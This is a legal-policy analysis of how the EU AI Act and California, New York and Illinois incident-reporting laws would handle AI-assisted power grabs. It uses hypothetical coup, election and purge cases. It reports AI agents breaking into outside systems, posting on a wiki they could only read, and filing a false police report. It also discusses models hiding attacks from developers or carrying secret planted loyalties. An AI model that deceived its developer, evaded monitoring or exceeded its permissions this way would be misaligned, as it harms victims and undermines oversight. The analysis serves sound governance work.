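Under the AI Act, a guard's night in hospital would be enough to count as one of the listed harms. Under the state laws, the injury counts only in combination with something else, and the weights incident does not apply if the plotters use an ordinary business account. A developer therefore has less to report when plotters rent its model than when they steal it, even if the model does the same work in both cases.

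Even when the officers steal the weights, the injury must result from the theft. If they beat a guard at the data centre on their way out, the link is obvious. It is less obvious if a soldier injures a guard at a ministry a month later, during an arrest that the stolen model planned. The developer could argue that the officers would have got the same plan from a commercial account. That argument fails if they stole the weights to remove the model's refusals and then used it for something the commercial version would not do. The state definitions do not include the words "directly or indirectly", which appear in the AI Act.

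If the developer had published the weights for anyone to download, there would be no theft. The officers could alter the model, and as long as the licence allowed it, neither the access nor the modification would be unauthorised.

The list of conduct includes an unsupervised cyberattack, but the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" is hard to apply. Suppose the officers choose the telephone network as the target, start an AI agent at midnight and leave to arrest ministers. They made the most important decision and could have stopped the agent, but nobody watched it for several hours, and the phrase describes how the conduct proceeds more than who ordered it. A court could decide either way on whether they exercised meaningful oversight. Oddly, officers who watch the agent and approve each step keep the event outside the definition.

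An attack could plausibly cause over $1 billion in damage if it destroyed equipment across a national network or erased financial records. But the damage must also result from conduct the laws cover, and they don't cover supervised sabotage, however much damage it causes.

The last row is the only one in which a single change probably makes the event reportable. A model that conceals an attack from its developer subverts the developer's monitoring. It also arguably evades the developer's control, which is listed conduct whether or not the officers are supervising. The developer would then have to judge whether this shows a materially increased risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That risk is fairly easy to argue when the attack is on a capital's mobile network, which people use to call ambulances.

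### Lawful activity of the federal government

Under all three laws, a risk from lawful federal government activity is not a catastrophic risk. The exclusion therefore affects the catastrophic harm and deception types of incident, but not stolen weights or loss of control. If a federal agency lost control of a model it was using and the model injured a soldier, the developer would still have to report the incident.

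The exclusion is sensible because a state that treated lawful federal operations as catastrophes would invite a constitutional challenge. It doesn't affect the three invented cases, which fail the definition for other reasons, but it would matter in a more violent one. Suppose a president orders troops to clear a protest, a frontier model directs their armed drones without supervision, and 60 people are seriously injured. The developer has no catastrophic harm to report if the operation was lawful. Otherwise it has a critical safety incident, which it must report within 72 hours in New York.

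The injuries count only if the drones' conduct would be a crime such as assault if a human did it, and a soldier who uses lawful force does not commit assault. So the company has to conclude that the federal government broke the law before it has anything to report. American courts also tend to presume that officials have acted properly, which gives a developer's lawyers a further reason not to report. Companies face a similar problem with government customers under the AI Act's point on fundamental rights.

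An attempted coup by army officers should not benefit from the exclusion, because officers acting against the government are not carrying out its lawful activity. Purges and self-coups are harder to judge, because those in power can often cite a statute as legal authority. The exclusion covers only the federal government, so it does not protect a foreign government or a governor who uses AI to stay in office.

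California's act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could produce such a conflict, and this limit could affect all four kinds of incident.

### Deadlines and recipients

The states differ more on procedure than on definitions. The table compares their rules for reporting a critical safety incident.

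| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it occurred, or learns facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did | learns facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
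| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Section 15 of the Illinois Act sets out the state's reporting duty, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to build a detection process fast enough to meet it.

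The states' reporting deadlines would differ in the version of the coup case where the officers stole the weights and a guard was injured as a result. The arrests take place on 1 June. On 3 June the developer's security staff find evidence that the officers were running a stolen copy of its model and that the copy had planned the raid. On 10 June an internal investigation confirms this. In New York and Illinois, the evidence found on 3 June probably supports a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the reports are due on 6 June. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 10 June, so its report would be due on 25 June. If discovery means finding the first solid evidence, the report is due on 18 June. It is unclear under SB 53 which reading is right.

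The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) joins the two starting points for the reporting deadline with "or". A developer might claim that it can choose the later date, but the reasonable-belief clause would then have almost no effect. Illinois avoids the problem by using only reasonable belief.

The 24-hour warning is of limited help against a coup in progress, because a developer owes it only if the immediate danger to people comes from a critical safety incident. One of the four kinds of incident must therefore have occurred already, and all of them except deception require harm. If a developer found in its logs that soldiers planned to storm a parliament that evening, the state laws would not require it to warn anyone, despite the obvious danger. It could still call the police.

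A report gives the date, why the event qualifies, and a short, plain statement of what happened. The agencies must provide forms that also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company can amend its report later. Members of the public can also report incidents, and all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. The agencies may pass reports to other parts of government but don't have to, though New York's office must at least consider sending them to the attorney general.

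The reports go to emergency planners and, in New York, to a department that regulates banks and insurers. Only Illinois also sends every report directly to its attorney general. None of the three states sends them to election officials. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's office can also make rules, though a rule that contradicted the statute's definition would be open to challenge.

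All three laws allow a developer to comply by following a federal incident-reporting regime that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. In California and Illinois, that regime doesn't have to require any report to the state, so if the federal government were behind an incident, it could be the only government to receive the report. New York requires developers to send its office a copy at the same time as they report to the federal authorities.

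### What California changed in September 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California AI laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither changed the definition of a critical safety incident or the duty to report one. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors. The laws regulate auditors but don't require any company to hire one.

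An executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September is more relevant. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that the order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend, with the help of national experts, whether to extend incident reporting to loss-of-control events. SB 53 already covers loss of control that kills or injures someone, so an extension would presumably drop the requirement of death or injury. This could matter a great deal for models that escape their test environments, but it would not cover the coup, election or purge cases, in which the models do what their users want.

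SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definitions of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk".

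## Failed attempts, near misses and what AI companies reported in 2026

In the coup case, the attempt fails but still causes an outage, and ministers are detained. If the police or the AI company stopped the same plot a week earlier, it would cause none of the harms that the reporting laws list. The AI Act requires a report only if one of those harms occurs. The American state laws also require harm, unless a model deceives its own developer, and a plot can go ahead without that.

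### Harm, near misses and hazards

The OECD's 2024 definitions cover danger as well as harm. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The OECD also defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. This definition fits a successful coup better than anything in the four laws.

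The coup case as described meets the OECD's definition of an ordinary incident, which covers harmful use of AI and doesn't require the disruption of infrastructure to be irreversible.

The OECD's term "hazard" covers near misses, in which somebody acts but the harm doesn't follow. For example, soldiers might drive to a minister's house and find that she is abroad. The term also covers dangers that nobody has acted on, such as a finished arrest plan in an officer's chat history. Both count because the OECD's only test is whether harm could plausibly follow. But a convoy on the road is much better evidence of intent than a document, which might be part of a novel or a staff college exercise.

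The AI Act doesn't mention near misses. The Code of Practice does, in three places, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article on a consultancy's website:

- Under Measure 1.3, a company must fully reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the systemic risks from its models are no longer acceptable.
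- Under Measure 7.6, the same finding is a reason to update a model's Model Report, the document in which the company justifies releasing it.
- Under Measure 2.1, companies use information about near misses when they identify systemic risks.

A signatory therefore has to track near misses, but Commitment 9, on reporting, covers only serious incidents. The AI Office could still learn of some near misses indirectly, because signatories give it access to their Model Reports and later updates. It probably wouldn't learn of a foiled plot this way. The company would have to decide that the plot had changed its view of the model's risks, and it could just as easily decide that its safeguards had worked, since it caught the plotters.

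### A plot found at the planning stage

Suppose the company's abuse team finds the officers' account a week before the coup. The model has already drafted the orders and a timetable for the arrests, and the company closes the account. The OECD would call this a hazard, but nobody has a duty to report it. The table shows how the classification changes as the plot advances. The Code column assumes that the provider has signed the Code.

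| How far the plot gets | OECD term | Serious incident (AI Act) | Report under the Code | Critical safety incident (US states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help and the officers give up | Probably neither | No | No | No |
| The model drafts the plans and the company closes the account | Hazard | No | No | No |
| Soldiers set out and loyal troops turn them back | Hazard | No | No | No |
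| The cyberattack begins and the operator blocks it | Hazard | No | Arguable | No |
| The coup case as described | Incident | Probably not | Plausible, as a cyberattack | No |

The second row needs a qualification, because the officers' use of the ministers' data to plan the arrests probably infringes EU data-protection law before anyone acts. That still isn't a serious incident on the Commission's draft reading, for the same reasons as in the full coup case.

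Even the OECD's wording leaves a company with a hard judgment, because it doesn't specify how likely harm must be to count as plausible. A colonel planning a coup and a novelist writing about one may ask for the same timetable, and the company could tell them apart only by the account details and the rest of the conversation.

A plot may also consist of many small steps, none of them alarming on its own. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticize the Commission's draft guidance on this point, citing the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and the stock market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The OECD's definitions include a "series of events", which matters for the election case because no single false post would do noticeable harm.

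### The Hugging Face intrusion

Several incidents in 2026 show how companies interpret the EU reporting threshold and what they report when the law is unclear. Most involved models that misbehaved during testing, with no customer plotting anything, so they are indirect evidence about attempts to seize power.

During the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI's models were running under reduced safeguards for internal cybersecurity evaluations, and the main one was a research model used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The next day, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia.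 UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. These first contacts were bilateral, and the officials were still considering whether to follow up more formally.

OpenAI also notified the AI Office under the AI Act, as Bastians and Herbosch argue it had to. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) consider the duty unclear because the intrusion caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. They cite Bastians and Herbosch for the view that the definition arguably doesn't cover the intrusion.

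The two positions are compatible if the duty to report comes from something other than the four harms. The Code of Practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that naturally covers models breaking into another company's systems. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. A company that follows the Code would report such an intrusion, but one that relied on the statute alone could argue that it had no duty to do so.

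A second legal difficulty is that the Article 55 duties attach when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the main model. The Act also exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, some lawyers argue that this puts the whole episode outside the Act's reach. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and models that have entered another company's live systems have plainly left the laboratory, though not by design. OpenAI's account also refers to several models, so the exemption would not settle the matter if any of the others was already on the market.

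### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for software developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The agents stored results there and left answers and hints for later agents. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reported that they had permission to read the site but not to post on it.

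OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the AI Office. On 7 September, while discussing the wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he would not give the date. Euronews (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* both linked the report to the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki episode.

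Euractiv is more likely to be right. Its article came later and dealt with each episode separately, whereas Regnier's quoted words don't identify which incident the report covered. He may have been referring to the Hugging Face report. It may also be that OpenAI filed something about the wiki and Euractiv was mistaken.

The legal case for reporting the wiki episode is weak. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) tests the episode against the four harms and finds that only serious harm to property is arguable, because the agents wrote all over someone else's website. None of the Code's deadlines obviously fits either, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026).

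If OpenAI did report it, that would be an example of a company reporting an event below the threshold. The assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing makes this easier, and a company under this much scrutiny has reason to be cautious. If OpenAI didn't report it, it probably read the definition much as Hennis does.

### RubyGems and the incidents that companies disclosed late

On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

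Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, since the one episode it certainly reported was also its worst. The inference is reasonable but rests on very few cases. Another explanation for RubyGems is that OpenAI disputed the facts. If it believed its agents only fetched public files, it would have seen nothing to report even under a broad definition.

Outside the EU, companies were slow even to tell the victims. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and accepted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by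 an outside laboratory, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its models had sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) recalled. The report was a hazard because it could have sent armed officers to an innocent person's home. On the published facts, however, it wasn't a critical safety incident, because nobody was injured and nothing suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. By the end of November, no known breakout had clearly met the definition in the American state laws, according to Fischer and Presta.

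### How the authorities responded

The Commission has mostly asked companies for information. It sent its first requests to more than 30 providers in August. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

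On 6 November, the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that both companies had filed reports, but these didn't give a full picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

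Some press reports call this an investigation, which probably overstates how formal it is. Virkkunen told reporters that the first step is always a request for information and that opening an investigation was also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the companies always have to report any incident. Article 55 covers only serious ones, so either she was simplifying or the Commission favours a wider reading than the text supports. The Commission has not publicly found that any company broke the reporting duty.

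In the United States, a task force created by President Trump ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae, which cited Axios. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and co-leads the task force, argued in September that the logs showed AI systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. If the order covers systems that cause trouble by following instructions, it could apply to a plotter's use of a model more easily than the state laws do. It's unclear how the order defines an incident or what happens to a company that ignores it.

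### OpenAI's reporting framework

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found no public information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI now has two relevant documents. One of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection, investigation and reporting to outside bodies. The framework also treats harmful manipulation as a risk category, which is relevant to the election case.

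The second document followed the wiki episode. OpenAI had said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, the industry's term for models acting in ways nobody intended. On 16 September, it published a misalignment-reporting framework along with further cases of misalignment. According to Euractiv, the framework sets up an internal process meant to speed up incident reporting.

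This could reveal more events like the wiki episode. It would help little with the three invented cases, because in each one the model or tool does roughly what its users want. The exception is the errors in the voter rolls, which come from a specialised program that OpenAI didn't make. A framework for misalignment would cover the coup case only if the model did something the officers hadn't asked for, such as hiding the attack from its developer.

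Companies can also warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute describes the agreement as limited to national security and public safety, with few details about how it works in practice. It would seem to cover a cyberattack on a capital's telephone network, but probably not a loyalty score for civil servants.

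### Voluntary reports of political misuse

AI companies already publish reports on customers who use their models for political ends. These reports are the closest real parallels to the three cases. The companies' own threat-intelligence teams produce them, outside any statutory process.

The best parallels for the election case are in a report that OpenAI published in June 2025. OpenAI had banned accounts that it linked to a marketing company in the Philippines. The accounts generated large numbers of short comments on Philippine politics for Facebook and TikTok, many of them praising President Marcos. OpenAI had also banned accounts, apparently from Russia, that wrote German-language posts about Germany's 2025 election. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media for several clients. Claude wrote the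 comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply.

The parallels with the purge case are less exact. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit code and write sales pitches for a social-media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI noticed the scheme even though the tool appeared to run on another company's openly available model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, by comparing travel bookings with police records.

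In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that resembles a plot found at the planning stage. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. ChatGPT had not malfunctioned, and its refusal may have made no difference to the outcome. No reporting law required OpenAI to disclose the political operation, even though it was under way when the company learned of it.

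Google and Microsoft publish similar material. In January 2025, Google reported that influence operations linked to Iran, China and Russia had used Gemini for research, translation and writing. Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of that use. In April 2024, Microsoft reported that a group linked to China had spread AI-generated content during Taiwan's presidential election, including a fake audio clip of a former candidate. Microsoft was mostly describing activity on platforms it did not run, which it could observe without having supplied the model.

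None of these companies has publicly identified any of these disclosures as a legal incident report. Most of the disclosures came before there was a duty to report. Article 55 began to apply in August 2025 and SB 53 in January 2026, so only the October 2025 and February 2026 disclosures came after either law took effect, and neither involved a harm on the legal lists. A company could have filed a report confidentially, because the AI Office doesn't publish the reports it receives, but there is no sign that any did.

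The clearest case of a company working with the authorities involved a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including government agencies. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities while it investigated. A sensible company would do roughly the same on discovering the officers in the coup case. Anthropic described its work with the authorities as cooperation and did not mention a report under the AI Act.

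### What companies would probably do in the three cases

The coup case is the most likely to reach an authority. OpenAI notified the AI Office of an intrusion that disrupted no telephone service, so a signatory to the Code would find it hard to stay silent if it traced a capital's 30-hour outage to its model. Tracing the outage would be harder than the investigation in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was examining its own models on its own systems. Here the evidence would be in a customer's account and in someone else's damaged network.

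Companies have a mixed record on detection. Outside researchers found the wiki messages, and outsiders brought the RubyGems episode to light. But the threat-intelligence reports show that companies do catch political customers, including some who request nothing more technical than a proposal or a batch of comments. In the election case, a team that looks for covert campaigns would have a fair chance of noticing thousands of false local accounts. It would then probably close them and might publish a description some months later, possibly after the vote.

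The purge case is the least likely to lead to even a voluntary disclosure. The published examples of surveillance mostly involve foreign governments that the company doesn't serve, and often users who broke its rules. A ministry that buys a loyalty-scoring tool is a customer with a contract, and it may be acting under a statute. Under Article 73, a report on the ministry would also go to an authority in the same state.

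## When the developer, the user or the authority takes part

Reporting laws suit accidents better than attempts to seize power. After an accident, the developer usually wants the harm to stop, and the official who reads the report wants to prevent the next one. In an attempt to seize power, the customer may hide its purpose from the developer, the developer's leaders may be among the plotters, or the official may answer to the plotters.

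### When the user is the plotter

In the coup case, the officers know everything about the plot but have no duty to report it. The developer may have a duty to report, but what it knows depends on how the officers accessed its model.

| How the plotters reach the model | What the developer can usually see | How it would probably learn of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business account | Prompts and outputs for as long as it keeps them, and account details | Its own monitoring, or a search of its logs after the news |
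| Business account without stored data | Account details, volume of use, perhaps warnings from automated filters | A filter, or the news |
| Another company's cloud service | Little or nothing | The cloud company, or the news |
| Closed government network | Almost nothing | The government |
| The plotters' own machines | Nothing | The police, or the news |

Even an ordinary business account leaves an incomplete record. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept its business customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and it let approved customers opt out of storage. If the officers took three months to prepare, only the last month would still be in the logs when the soldiers moved. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That rule doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, and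 the American laws don't require companies to keep logs at all.

Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want an account without stored data, so asking for one isn't suspicious. The developer can still run an automated filter over each request as it arrives. Such filters are fairly good at recognising attack code but much worse at recognising a roster of arrest teams. If the developer keeps no text, nobody can later read what the filter missed.

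Plotters who work for the government may be able to use a model that its developer can't monitor. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network for US intelligence agencies that was cut off from the internet. If officials misused a model on such a network, the developer would depend on the government to tell it. A model with published weights is even harder to monitor, because plotters can run it on their own computers. State laws still bind its developer if the model is large enough, but the developer can learn of an incident only from outsiders.

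It's also unclear when a developer counts as knowing something. Suppose the attack code is in the developer's logs on the day of the coup, and a filter flagged the account a week earlier, but no analyst has read the warning. On the most natural reading of SB 53, the developer hasn't "discovered" anything until a person looks. New York's and Illinois' wording, which refers to a developer "learning facts", suggests the same.

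American health-privacy rules are stricter, because they treat a data breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. The AI laws don't include that wording, so a court would have to read that standard into them. In the EU, data-protection authorities treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one happened, and they expect it to investigate suspicions promptly. A similar reading of the AI Act would probably give the developer a few days to work through its queue.

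A company that searches less for incidents therefore has fewer to report. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give up some of this advantage, since they agree to search outside sources for incidents. California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. A developer that promised to review flagged accounts within a day but took three weeks could face a penalty, so promising very little would be safer.

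### When insiders are the plotters

Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most dangerous source of hidden loyalties, because a chief executive could plant one without any other human knowing. It cites experiments in which researchers produced models that hid their true goals until they could act on them. It also expects detection to be hardest when a company is far ahead of its overseers.

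SB 53's deception clause is the obvious candidate here, but it covers only deception "against the frontier developer". It's debatable whether deception that the chief executive planted meets that condition.

The developer is the company, and a company knows things only through people. American courts usually attribute a senior officer's knowledge to the company he works for. Under that rule, the company knew about the loyalty from the start, so the model did not deceive it. Courts make an exception for officers who act entirely against their company's interests. That exception seems to fit a chief executive who secretly used the main product for his own ends, but he could argue that the plan would have made the company the most powerful in the world. Courts also tend to refuse the exception when the wrongdoer is in effect the company's only decision-maker. The clause would therefore work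 better at a company with an assertive board than at one where the founder controls the votes.

The clause refers to the developer's "controls or monitoring", which consist of a safety team, auditors and written procedures. On the simpler and better reading, a model that fools them has subverted the developer's monitoring, no matter who arranged it. A court that followed the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally could adopt this reading without deciding what the company knew.

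The clause also excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and an audit for secret loyalties is that kind of evaluation. If the model has lied only during the audit, the finding isn't a critical safety incident. A model with a dormant loyalty may not have "used" any technique yet. The developer must also find a materially increased catastrophic risk. That is easy to argue if the armed forces use the model, because a model that obeys its maker over its commander is evading its user's control, and soldiers' weapons can kill more than fifty people. It is much harder to argue if the model only passes a ministry's draft laws to its maker.

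The clause on stolen or altered weights is less useful here. It requires an injury, and it covers modifications only if they are unauthorised, but the chief executive may be the person who authorises them.

EU law deals better with a case in which the chief executive knows about the secret loyalty. The Commission's draft guidance measures malfunction partly against the provider's own technical documentation, which wouldn't mention such a loyalty. A model that acted on one would therefore count as malfunctioning, whatever its maker privately intended. The malfunction would still have to lead to one of the four listed harms to be a serious incident.

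Even if the event is reportable, somebody has to file the report. Suppose a junior engineer finds the loyalty and tells her manager. The company has arguably discovered it, so the deadline is running, but the decision to report goes up to the executive who planted it. The health-privacy rules also deal with this problem, by treating a breach as discovered once any member of staff other than the person who committed it knows about it. None of the AI laws contains an equivalent. The company, not the executive, pays any penalty for a missed report, so an executive who expects to control a government soon has little reason to worry about it.

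### Employees who report a plot

The engineer could still report what she knows, and California's protections for employees who do so are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added. They define a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under section 1107.1, a frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee for certain disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for frontier developers.

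The table compares this with the other rules that could protect her.

| Rule | Who has protection | What the person must believe | Who may receive the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1107.1 | Covered employees | With reasonable cause: danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate |
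| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | With reasonable cause: a breach of the law | Government and law enforcement, superiors, colleagues who can investigate |
| Illinois AI act, section 20 | Covered employees | As in 1107.1, for the Illinois act | As in 1107.1, plus the state emergency agency |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, section 15 | All employees | In good faith: the employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial danger | Government, courts, superiors |
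| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Reasonably: the employer's conduct breaks the law or endangers public health or safety | Public bodies, supervisors |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with AI Act Article 87 | Workers, including civil servants, contractors, former staff and applicants | On reasonable grounds: a breach of the AI Act or of other EU law on the Directive's list | Employer's channel, public authorities, sometimes the public |

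New York's entry is a general labour law because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. California's section 1107.1 omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though the company itself would report to that office. An employee who wrote to it would have to rely on section 1102.5.

Suppose first that the employee finds the officers' plot in a customer's account. Section 1107.1 doesn't protect her if she reports it. She can't know that the coup will be bloodless, but the model is only drafting orders and helping with a supervised cyberattack, neither of which counts towards a catastrophic risk. Her employer hasn't broken SB 53 either.

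Section 1102.5 probably does protect her. Conspiring to overthrow the US government by force is a federal crime. It is also a federal crime for someone in the United States to conspire to kidnap people abroad, which covers the arrest of foreign ministers. The lawbreaker doesn't have to be her employer. In 2015 a California appeal court upheld a verdict for a dental worker who lost her job after telling the police that she suspected a colleague of stealing her ring.

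In Illinois and New York, the general laws protect reports about the employer's own activities, policies or practices. An employee in Chicago who reported a customer's plot would have to argue that continuing to serve the customer was such a practice. That argument is reasonable if her managers knew about the plot and left the account open, but weak if she went to the police before telling them.

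A covered employee is better protected if she reports a plot by her own chief executive, because the second ground in section 1107.1 has no casualty threshold. A large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights against modification by "internal or external parties", as well as the internal governance that ensures the framework is carried out. Secretly training a loyalty into a model would almost certainly violate that framework. If the company then published a safety report on the model that left this out, it might also have made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An employee who reported a bloodless insider plot would therefore usually be protected, and if the case went to court, her employer would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

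An engineer who prepares training data is well placed to notice a hidden loyalty, but she may not be a covered employee. If she isn't, she would have to rely on section 1102.5.

Large frontier developers in California and Illinois must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If she accuses an officer, the developer doesn't have to share the disclosure with him, but the law doesn't forbid it. If she has found the loyalty but doesn't know who planted it, she can't accuse anyone, so her report goes to every officer, including the culprit if he is one. New York's law has a different weakness, which is that employees must generally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, although they may skip this step if they reasonably fear that the employer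 would destroy evidence.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. A serious incident need not involve an infringement, since a developer whose model helped a coup may have broken no rule. A developer whose model has a hidden loyalty may have broken several rules before any incident occurs. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines to include foreseeable effects on public security and on "the society as a whole". The definition does not require deaths, so an employee who reports a bloodless insider plot has a stronger claim to protection in the EU than in any of the three states.

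The Directive is less helpful if the plotters are customers, because treason is a matter for national law. But the areas it covers include data protection, and it applies to breaches in organisations that an employee deals with through her work, so she could report the officers' misuse of the ministers' home addresses. Some countries have gone further. For example, Germany's 2023 whistleblower law covers any criminal offence, as well as statements by civil servants that breach their duty of loyalty to the constitution. Neither the Directive nor the German law overrides the rules on classified information, so an army officer who exposed the plot would have less protection than the engineer.

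If Forethought's scenario came about and only AI systems knew of the loyalty, there would be no employee to protect.

### Reports from the public

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a portal for confidential reports. The person reporting has to explain why the event qualifies, which few people without legal training could do. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. A dismissed civil servant would also have trouble meeting the definition of a critical safety incident. Critics told CalMatters, a California news site, that SB 53 doesn't cover systems that governments use to profile or score people.

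The EU is more open. Anyone with grounds to believe someone has infringed the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the AI Office has run an anonymous online channel for whistleblowers since November 2025. The dismissed civil servant could complain about social scoring without having to show that a serious incident had occurred.

### When the authority answers to the plotters

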